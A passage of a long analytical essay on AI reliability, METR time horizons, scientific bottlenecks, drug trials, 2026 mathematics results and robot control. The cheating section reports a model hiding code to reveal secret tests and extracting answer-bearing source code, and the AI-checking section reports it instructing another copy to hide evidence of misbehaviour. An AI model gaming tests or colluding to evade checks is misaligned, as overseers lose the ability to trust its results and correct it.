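Some parts of AI research can't be easily checked. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's evidence on the abilities that matter for automating research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Keeping the best of many attempts doesn't help if none of them is good.

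### Two models of failure over a long task

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest explanation of why models fail more often on longer tasks. A task consists of many steps, any of which can end the attempt, and the risk per minute of human working time stays constant. Success then declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

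chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and h is the 50% horizon, which acts as the model's half-life. A task twice as long as the horizon has a 25% chance of success, and one four times as long has about a 6% chance.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical statisticians use when risk changes over time. In the same notation,

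chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's formula. If k is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first. Hamilton estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton's version was probably better.

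Compared with a constant risk of failure (k = 1) and the same 50% horizon, a k below 1 means a higher success rate on tasks longer than that horizon and a lower one on shorter tasks. Claude Mythos Preview serves as the example, with its 50% horizon set at 16 hours. Its measured 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, and the falling-risk curve passes through that point if k is about 0.69. The last column uses the S-shaped logistic curve that METR fits, drawn through the same two points.

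| Success rate | Constant risk | Falling risk (k = 0.69) | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.1 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |

On a 64-hour task, the falling-risk curve gives a 16% chance of success, compared with 6% under constant risk. But anyone who needs 99% reliability could trust the model only with tasks that take a person a couple of minutes.

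These numbers are illustrative. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable on its present tasks, so 16 hours is an unstable lower bound, and the 99% figures lie outside the data. Small changes in the inputs also change the 99% figures a lot. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the model's 80% horizon at 4 hours, which would raise k to 0.82 and the 99% horizon to about 5 minutes. Ord reports that the Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, but the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is one twentieth as long.

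METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. One of its researchers estimated that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length. A simple statistical calculation gives the same number. If a model completes 300 independent tasks without a failure, you can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

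### How long the gap might last

In both models of failure, success depends only on the ratio of t to h. As long as k stays the same, doubling the 50% horizon also doubles the 80% and 99% horizons. Under constant risk, the 50% horizon is 69 times the 99% horizon, a gap of 6.1 doublings. In the falling-risk example, it is about 460 times as long, or 8.8 doublings. Horizons on METR's original chart had been doubling about every four months. At that rate, AI models would go from succeeding at half of 16-hour tasks to succeeding at 99% of them in two to three years.

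Poor reliability would then delay dependable work by a few years, so Marcus goes too far in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* when he writes that a graph of 50% success does not address reliable performance at all. METR found very similar trends at 50% and 80% success, so it expects similar growth at higher rates. Hamilton also found no sign that k improves as models get better, but on this arithmetic dependable work doesn't require k to improve.

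The most recent measurements are less tidy. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took these values from METR's data file in October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about 2.4 times and the 80% horizon only 1.4 times. This could mean that dependable performance is improving more slowly, but the confidence intervals are wide (5 to 61 hours for Opus 4.6 at 50%). The method could also produce the pattern. METR's researcher explained that the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so improving on the hardest tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon even if the model hasn't become worse at anything.

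Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not be equally hard either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allowed difficulty to rise unevenly with the time people need for a task, and found that it barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. So progress toward dependable performance could look fast on tasks that take a few minutes and then slow down on longer ones.

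Figures from ordinary work inside AI companies are much lower than METR's. Naam reports that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Horizons predicted from the models' benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Even a full tenfold correction would leave a gap of three to four times. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on this work grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. If growth stays that slow, the two-to-three-year estimate is too short, even for AI research.

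### What happens when a model tries again

According to METR, a model with a 50% success rate falls somewhere between having an even chance at every task and always completing the same half of them. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This limits what retries can achieve. If every attempt at every task had a 50% chance of success, ten attempts and a perfect way to check the results would raise the success rate to 99.9%. With GPT-5's pattern, and a 50% chance per attempt on the third of tasks with mixed results, ten attempts would raise it only to about 67%. Further attempts would add almost nothing unless the agent tried something different or another model took over.

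The same pattern makes it harder to tell whether risk really falls during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling-risk curve even when the risk within every task is constant. Suppose a model has a constant half-life of 64 hours on easy tasks and 4 hours on hard ones, in equal numbers. It succeeds at half of all 12-hour tasks. On 24-hour tasks it succeeds 39% of the time, where the same constant risk on every task would give 25%, because nearly all the remaining successes come from the easy group.

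Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao's analysis found no evidence that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. For five leading models in METR's older data, it suggested either that the risk rises, as it would if errors compound, or that tasks become difficult for AI faster than they become long for people. This pattern is weaker in newer data, and it disappears for the leading models when Zhao keeps only the tasks for which METR timed real people. Hamilton's k therefore describes success across a collection of tasks and is a poor guide to whether an agent that has worked well for six hours deserves more trust in the seventh.

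Consistency partly helps businesses. If a firm knew which tasks a model always completes, it could rely on the model for those tasks today, even if the model's average success rate were low. But the firm would have to identify those tasks by testing the model on its own work, and new kinds of task would keep coming up.

### Passing a test and doing the job

All these success rates depend on who decides what counts as success. Reed's evidence that automatic graders accept a lot of bad code comes from an experiment by METR (2026). Four maintainers of three widely used open-source projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that AI had written for SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

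Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR had them review human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and they approved only 68%. METR treated 68% as a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, it found that about half of the AI patches that passed the automatic tests were not good enough to merge. On average, the AI models scored 24 percentage points lower with human reviewers than with the automatic grader.

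Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke something else. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards, and a larger share of newer models' failures were of this milder kind. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model it tested dates from September 2025. The experiment is good evidence that test scores overstate how much of the work is finished, but weak evidence about how far today's models would fall short.

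Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write them to confirm one particular fix, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well.

Cheating distorts the figures much more. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard harness. On one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and on another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

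| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measure of the model's ability. Excluding the attempts removed all data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as failures may understate what the model could have done honestly.

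Cheating is a particular problem for research that makes many attempts and keeps the best. If one attempt in a hundred exploits a flaw in the test and gets a perfect score, a company that runs a thousand attempts and keeps the top result will almost certainly keep one of those attempts. Automated research can therefore work with a low success rate, but it needs a check that stays reliable over a very large number of attempts.

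### Self-driving cars

In driving, by contrast, attempts are easy to repeat, but a single bad one can kill someone. In 2005, a car from Stanford University won a race organised by the US Defense Department by driving itself 132 miles across the Mojave Desert, on a course without ordinary traffic. Developers spent the next fifteen years largely on handling situations that come up rarely. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix in 2020, and has since expanded to other cities.

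The failure models may explain why that took so long. METR estimated that Tesla's driving software took about 20 months to double its performance. At that pace, the 6.1 to 8.8 doublings between succeeding half the time and succeeding 99% of the time would take 10 to 15 years. The match with Waymo's history is partly luck, since Waymo uses a different system and passengers expect far better than 99%. But the same gap would take two or three years to close in a field where performance doubles every four months, and more than a decade where it doubles every 20 months. How long the need for reliability delays AI's use in a profession therefore depends heavily on how fast AI is improving at that profession's work.

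Proving that a driverless car is safe takes time as well. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To be 95% confident that its fleet does no worse, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death. A thousand cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year would take five years to drive that far, and a major change to the software could make some of the old evidence irrelevant. Companies can learn sooner from minor crashes and simulations, but only if these predict fatal crashes.

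Most office work doesn't need this level of proof. An AI that drafts marketing copy can be wrong one time in ten without hurting anybody. Driving is a better guide to surgery, air traffic control or running a power grid. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tests resemble these jobs least, since METR itself says that very few of its tasks punish a single mistake.

### Checking by other AIs

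A company that can build a dependable system from unreliable models doesn't have to wait for a dependable model. Suppose an AI does a task correctly 80% of the time, and a second AI catches 90% of the bad results while wrongly rejecting 5% of the good ones. Of every 100 results, 78 pass and 2 of those are wrong, so 97% of the results that pass are correct, compared with 80% without the check. The other 22 go back for another attempt or to a person.

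The gain depends on the two models making different mistakes. If the second model misses half of the bad results, 12% of what passes is still wrong. Models with similar training are likely to miss the same errors, and the freelance projects included a fake that an AI judge could easily have missed. A model might also mislead its checker. During the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI reported incidents to METR that included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

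Checking works best where the second AI can run a program, a proof checker or a calculation against the bank's records. In those fields, it may close much of the gap quickly. It helps much less with a business strategy, because the checker has the same incomplete information as the model that wrote the strategy.

### Reorganising work around the failures

Waymo began in a limited area instead of waiting for a car that could drive anywhere. Other firms can similarly give AI the cases it handles well and send the rest to people. They can also split work into stages that are easy to inspect, or let AI prepare payments that take effect only after someone approves them.

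Dependable work requires changes outside the model. Epoch AI uses email as an example. AI can write a reasonable reply in seconds, but even an accurate model can send the wrong email if it lacks information about what two colleagues agreed over lunch or whether the recipient wants the job on offer. Recording every conversation would supply the facts, but would create privacy and security problems.

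The savings from reorganisation may also grow more slowly than the horizon. METR's researcher warned that halving the number of human interventions an AI needs won't necessarily halve the human labour, because the remaining failures will probably be more complicated. If there are half as many failures but each takes twice as long to repair, the total repair work stays the same.

### Human error as the standard

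A 99% success rate may be too high a standard for work that human professionals get right 90% of the time. Epoch AI notes that in METR's tests, human success fell from nearly 100% on four-second tasks to about 50% on one-hour tasks. By that comparison, an AI with a one-hour horizon was already about as good as the people METR had hired.

However, many of those people failed because they lacked the right expertise or gave up, and the way METR paid them encouraged them to move on to easier tasks. A firm would hire someone qualified and expect that person to finish. Hamilton's estimates also suggest that people with the same 50% horizon as an AI would do better than the AI on very long tasks and worse on very short ones, although Zhao's objection applies to this comparison too.

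Maintainers approved 68% of the code that their own projects had already accepted, which is a reason not to demand perfection from AI. Lee (2026) observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that people may disagree about whether a finished task was done well. The fairest test would give experienced staff and AI the same work under normal conditions, let both revise it, and compare the harm caused by the remaining errors.

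A model and a human worker wouldn't be interchangeable even if they had the same error rate. Employers know from long experience how tired or careless people fail, and have designed second signatures, audits and professional insurance around those failures. If a thousand accountants each make a mistake in 1% of returns, the mistakes will mostly differ, but a thousand copies of one model might all misread the same new tax rule on the same day. Because of that risk, an insurer could reasonably charge more to cover the model even if it made fewer mistakes over the year.

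## Research that needs experiments outside the computer

Premise 5 concerns knowledge that has to come from physical experiments because nobody can work it out from existing texts. Even an AI scientist that never made a mistake would have to wait for cells to grow. AI research depends on such knowledge less than almost any other science does, so fast progress in AI research is a poor guide to how quickly other sciences would advance.

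### Why AI research is an unusual science

AI companies run their experiments on chips, and the same chips can run automated researchers. Buying more chips therefore lets a company run more researchers and more experiments, although the two compete for computing time. When a biology department hires more researchers, it has to obtain any extra mice for their experiments separately.

AI experiments also produce results in hours or weeks, and a program can usually score them. They are easy to control because a researcher can copy a neural network, change one detail of how the copy trains, and compare two otherwise identical systems. A doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient, so medical researchers compare groups large enough for the differences between patients to average out.

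The table compares AI research with five other fields. The entries are rough, and each field includes much faster and much slower work.

| Field | Wait for a result | Main cost | Clarity of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Hours to weeks | Computing time | Usually a score, though models can cheat and small gains can be noise |
| Mathematics | Hours or days, if a computer checks the proof | Computing time | Complete on correctness, silent on importance |
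| Chemistry | Hours to weeks | Materials and instruments | Fairly good, since chemists can measure what they made |
| Biology | Days or weeks for cells, months for animals | Laboratories, organisms, skilled staff | Noisy |
| Medicine | Years, or decades for long-term effects | Patients and hospital time | Poor when a drug has a small effect |
| Social science | Often years | Cooperation of people and governments | Poor, since conditions rarely repeat |

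Even a perfect analyst would have trouble with the last row. If a government changes how schools teach reading, researchers have to wait about twenty years to see the effect on pupils' earnings, and by then the job market will have changed too.

### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the best-known estimate of how much AI could speed up biology. He predicts that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He defines powerful AI, both there and in *The Adolescence of Technology*, as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that can also direct work in the physical world.

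Amodei starts with the idea behind weak links, that more of one input adds little once another runs short. He suggests asking how much extra intelligence helps with a task, and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful. In biology, the limits he names are a shortage of good data, the speed of the physical world and the complexity of living things, with rules and bureaucracy becoming important once trials on people begin. Physical laws set an absolute limit, but the other constraints can loosen over time, for example if AI finds a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals.

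His optimism depends on a claim about where progress comes from. He thinks about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as CRISPR gene editing, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. He believes that many more talented researchers could raise that rate at least tenfold, for three reasons:

- The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck.
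- Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing.
- Successful projects are often small and unpromising at first, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than money.

He adds that most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once. Ten times the rate for 5 to 10 years gives his figure of 50 to 100 years of progress.

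The second reason is weaker than it looks. We know in hindsight that CRISPR was worth pursuing, but a biologist in 1990 would have seen hundreds of other oddities that produced no important discovery. An AI would have to test many of these too, unless it could work out by reasoning which ones were worth pursuing. Some of the 25 years may also have been unavoidable, because researchers needed large collections of DNA sequences to work out what CRISPR does in bacteria. The first reason is also weaker than it looks, because scientists who make one famous discovery get better laboratories and students for the next.

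Amodei is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes a certain time. So he expects research on living things to have a minimum delay that extra intelligence can't remove, although a great deal of work can be done in parallel.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that Amodei seems to assume AI progress stops at roughly the level of the best people. If automated research produced something far beyond that, his forecast would be too low. Amodei had already written in a footnote that AI will probably help build better AI, but with less effect than people imagine because returns to intelligence diminish. The objection matters more for the later years of his forecast than for the first ones. A far more intelligent system might need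 fewer experiments, but those it still needed would take as long as before.

### Fewer experiments, or more at once

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, puts more weight on delays in physical research. It forecasts that desk-based research will flourish by 2030, while science that requires physical work will have advanced proportionally less. Any drug that regulators approve by then is already in development. Under current rules, Epoch AI considers it unlikely that AI's contributions will have led to approved drugs by 2030. It also expects strong incentives to get around these delays, but does not forecast whether that will happen.

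There are three ways to get around them: choosing better experiments, running more of them at the same time, and replacing some with simulations.

Suppose a biologist has a long list of possible treatments, each with a 10% chance of working in mice, and each test takes three months. Testing them one after another would take an average of ten tests, or two and a half years, to find one that works. If AI chose candidates with a 30% chance, the average would fall to about ten months. If the laboratory instead tested 22 of the original candidates at once, it would have a 90% chance of at least one success after three months. Running tests in parallel saves more time here than choosing better candidates, but it requires 22 groups of mice and the staff to look after them.

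Running tests in parallel works only when the biologist can list them in advance. If the results of each round suggest what to test next, eight three-month rounds take two years, no matter how many mice the laboratory has. Better judgement helps more in this case, because a scientist who learns twice as much from each round might need only four rounds.

Simulation could remove some rounds of experiments. Amodei cites AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as evidence that AI can solve important biological problems much better than people can. But AlphaFold learned from a large collection of protein shapes that scientists had measured over decades. No comparable record exists of how thousands of different compounds affect thousands of different people. Researchers would have to collect one before AI could learn to simulate trials well, and then run real trials to check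 the simulator.

### A drug-development example

Drug development shows how differently two kinds of improvement can work. The durations and chances below are illustrative round numbers. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a small group of people, phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it on a large group.

| Stage | Years | Chance of passing | Chance if AI halves the failure rate |
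|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and designing the compound | 3 | – | – |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 2 | – | – |
| Phase 1 | 2 | 50% | 75% |
| Phase 2 | 3 | 30% | 65% |
| Phase 3 | 3 | 60% | 80% |
| Regulator's review | 1 | 90% | 95% |

A successful drug takes 14 years to develop. Multiplying the original chances of passing each stage gives an 8.1% chance of approval, so if 100 drugs enter phase 1 each year, regulators eventually approve about 8 a year. Halving the failure rate at every stage raises the chance of approval to 37%.

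| Change | Years for one drug | Drugs approved a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 8 |
| AI designs the compound instantly | 11 | 8 |
| AI halves the failure rate at each stage | 14 | 37 |
| Both | 11 | 37 |

Instant design brings each drug forward by three years, which could save many lives, but it doesn't raise the number of approvals a year as long as only 100 drugs can enter trials. Halving the failure rate doesn't make any drug arrive sooner, but it more than quadruples the number approved. Phase 2 contributes the most to that gain. Halving failures there alone would more than double approvals, to about 18 a year. An AI that can identify the right biological target is therefore much more useful than one that quickly designs a molecule for the wrong target.

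The gain depends on hospitals being able to run more phase 3 trials, which are large and expensive. When fewer drugs fail early, more of them reach phase 3, and in this example the number rises from 15 a year to about 49. If a shortage of patients, doctors and hospital beds kept hospitals to 15 such trials a year, approvals would rise to about 11 a year instead of 37.

Better drugs could ease that shortage, which is Amodei's main reply about trials. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. A standard rule of thumb supports him:

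patients per group ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A trial needs about 400 patients in each group when d is 0.2, but only about 100 if a better drug doubles d to 0.4. Hospitals could then run four times as many trials with the same number of patients, which would more than cover the rise from 15 to 49.

Smaller trials recruit faster, but they don't shorten the time a drug needs to act. Detecting rare side effects also requires many patients. To be 95% confident that a harm affects fewer than one patient in a thousand, researchers have to observe about 3,000 patients without seeing it.

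Amodei thinks a drug that works very well could go through the whole process in about a year, and points to the COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months. In the example, cutting trials and review to one year and design time to zero would reduce the total from 14 years to 3. But the vaccines were a favourable case, because they prevented an infection that was spreading fast, so researchers could compare vaccinated and unvaccinated groups within months, and because governments spent enormous sums to run steps at the same time. A drug against ageing has no such advantage, and Amodei accepts that it would need a faster test than waiting decades for results.

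### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics does not have to wait for physical experiments, and it has moved faster than careful forecasters expected. *AI in 2030* listed proving a substantive new theorem without help among the tasks on which AI had not yet shown much improvement. In August 2026, OpenAI reported ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of computing at OpenAI's public prices. In September, an OpenAI model produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports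 that the solution took 88 hours, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. The results came from roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. That is about one group of published results for every eleven problems, which is good enough when each attempt takes little computing. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking.

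Mathematicians can confirm such results quickly when they come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. About 42% of the main results had one by late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Human readers have to check the rest. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. The error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones.

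The result that experts have examined most closely, a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, held up well. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), number theorists who worked through the proof call its implications "staggering". They had expected such a proof to need new concepts, but this one connected ideas they already knew. That fits Amodei's view that scientists overlook discoveries within existing knowledge, at least in a field where logic alone can confirm them.

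On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, written in 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers ran it through several independent checking programs and certified it the next day. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

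A Lean check establishes only that the code proves the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that the statement is the right one. The checkers did this for the Riemann hypothesis. For the Navier–Stokes solution, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The company has also announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium problem, but is withholding it while five physicists decide whether they believe it.

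Human understanding is now the slow part of mathematics. Fields Medal winner James Maynard notes in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody fully understands the new proof yet. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one mathematician found an OpenAI paper on a favourite problem so unintelligible that it would have gone "straight into the bin" at a journal. But an AI can use a checked theorem in its next proof even if no one understands it. Research that needs only true statements could therefore continue as fast as AI can do it, while people take much longer to decide which results matter.

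This progress in mathematics did not require fully automated AI research. At the time, Anthropic's own index rated none of the company's research as free of human involvement. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* attributes much of the progress to clear right and wrong answers, which code also has but biology mostly lacks. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

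### Biology and the laboratory

Anthropic set up a biology laboratory in 2026, and its first announced result shows how AI can save time on data analysis. Its scientists asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents spent 21 hours on the search, picked out 3,500 examples and narrowed them to 20. Beside one of them, an agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern that resembles CRISPR. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

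Claude found the enzyme system without lab work, and Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) acknowledges that the system's function is still unknown. Outside scientists call the finding interesting but preliminary, and no journal had peer-reviewed it when Scripps News reported on it. Biologists will have to make the enzyme and test it in cells to find out whether the system can edit genes. Claude may have saved a couple of months at the start of a project that could take years.

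Even the saving is disputed, because Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work contains essentially the same finding. He had used Claude extensively in that work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he said his team had been sharing its research with the model. In a similar dispute over Navier–Stokes, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies. If part of the answer was already available to a model, its result is weaker evidence of what it could discover alone.

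Automated laboratories could shorten the next stage. Amodei expects AI to work like the head of a laboratory, designing experiments and directing robots or people to carry them out. A robot that works all 168 hours of the week can do about four times as much as a technician who works 40, and it can start the next test as soon as a result comes in, even at night. Automation helps most in chemistry and protein engineering, where preparing and measuring samples takes much of the time. It helps less when cultures grow slowly. If a 14-day cycle consists of ten days of growth and four of handling, even an infinitely fast robot would shorten it only to ten days.

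Most laboratory work still has to be done by hand, and good advice doesn't immediately give people the manual skills they need. In a randomised trial with models from mid-2025, AI help did not significantly raise novices' success at laboratory tasks. The trial could have missed a modest effect, and today's models are much stronger. The result also doesn't apply to experienced biologists, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from better ideas. Still, it suggests that scores on written biology questions overstate how much a model helps with laboratory work.

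### Which sciences would speed up first

Mathematics is already speeding up, before AI research is fully automated. Theoretical computer science is close behind, and on 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. *AI in 2030* also forecasts early gains in software, weather-prediction methods and the first stages of molecular biology. In all these fields, researchers can test many ideas with a proof checker or against existing data.

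Chemistry would probably come next, especially where a robot can make and measure a sample within a day. Biology would speed up unevenly. Work on bacteria and isolated proteins could gain a lot from parallel experiments, but studies of ageing in mice would still be limited by how fast mice age. Progress in physics would also be uneven, because AI could improve a theory overnight, but testing it might require a new particle accelerator.

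Medicine and much of social science would take longest to benefit, because both need evidence about how people respond over time. Amodei's forecast for medicine is possible if AI finds drugs with effects large enough to make trials small and quick. Otherwise, the first few years of superhuman research would produce many promising compounds but relatively few new treatments.

These delays don't prevent superintelligence as forecasters define it. An AI could meet the definition by being far better than any biologist at reading the evidence and choosing the next experiment, even before trials had shown whether a particular compound damages the human liver. But a forecast of cures within a year or two of automated AI research needs to include an explanation of how the trials would finish in time.

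## Robots, factories and chip production

Premise 6 is that robots and factories turn designs into things in useful quantities. Any forecast of a transformed economy needs this premise, although it isn't part of superintelligence as forecasters define it. Someone has to manufacture a drug after it passes its trials, and a factory has to make the chip after someone designs a better one. The premise therefore depends on hands, motors, power stations and chip plants as well as on software.

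### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts or pass an intelligence test as well as an adult, and very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He thought this was because perception and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is so recent that people aren't very good at it.

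The paradox still describes AI's abilities well. AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, and no robot can reliably tidy an unfamiliar house. But *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review by the group Grid Robotics, offers a different explanation. Models can read and write software directly, tests check the results quickly, the internet holds decades of examples, and anyone can easily copy or reset a software environment. Robots lack each of these advantages to some degree.

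If that is the main reason, the gap should close wherever engineers can supply what is missing. They have largely done so for walking. A four-legged robot learned to cross uneven ground in about twenty minutes, using thousands of simulated robots practising in parallel. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, reports in *Introducing Helix 02* that it trained its balance and body controller in more than 200,000 parallel simulations and then transferred it directly to real machines. Walking is a very old skill in evolutionary terms, so a skill's evolutionary age is a poor guide to whether it will stay hard for robots.

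### General models as robot controllers

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) found that progress in general AI can carry over to robots. In the study, GPT-6 Astra controlled a two-armed robot on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tabletop tasks. At each turn, the model received camera images and the position of the arms, and chose where the grippers should go next. Ordinary software then worked out the joint movements. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 trials, a higher rate than any of the 40 publicly listed systems trained specifically to control robots. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.9% with the same setup.

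The table compares Astra with DM0.5, the best of the 40 trained systems.

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

Astra did best on tasks that required understanding what someone wanted. It correctly arranged pieces to form the largest number in 60% of attempts, compared with 5% for the best trained system. But it never succeeded at inserting tubes, which the best trained system did in 59% of attempts. In a game with tiles, it could pick the right tile but never completed the task.

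This is fairly good evidence for domain transfer, because the model improved greatly at controlling robots without anyone fine-tuning it for these tasks. It isn't conclusive, since OpenAI could have included robot data in Astra's earlier training. Zhang and colleagues also gave the language models a written description of each task, which the trained systems didn't get.

Other results depend heavily on the setup. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* lists RoboDojo scores for Astra as high as 85% when researchers gave it better tools and about a page of guidance per task. Another system's score fell from 47.1% to 1.0% when evaluators applied the benchmark's own step limit. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports 76% for Astra on a different two-armed benchmark, but only 19% on one where rival systems could learn from demonstrations on the same robot body.

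A general model can also supervise a trained controller. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) let Astra correct the movements proposed by a specialised controller, which still supplied 85.6% of the control steps. Automated researchers could probably improve both the model and the controller, but the controller needs practice data from robots.

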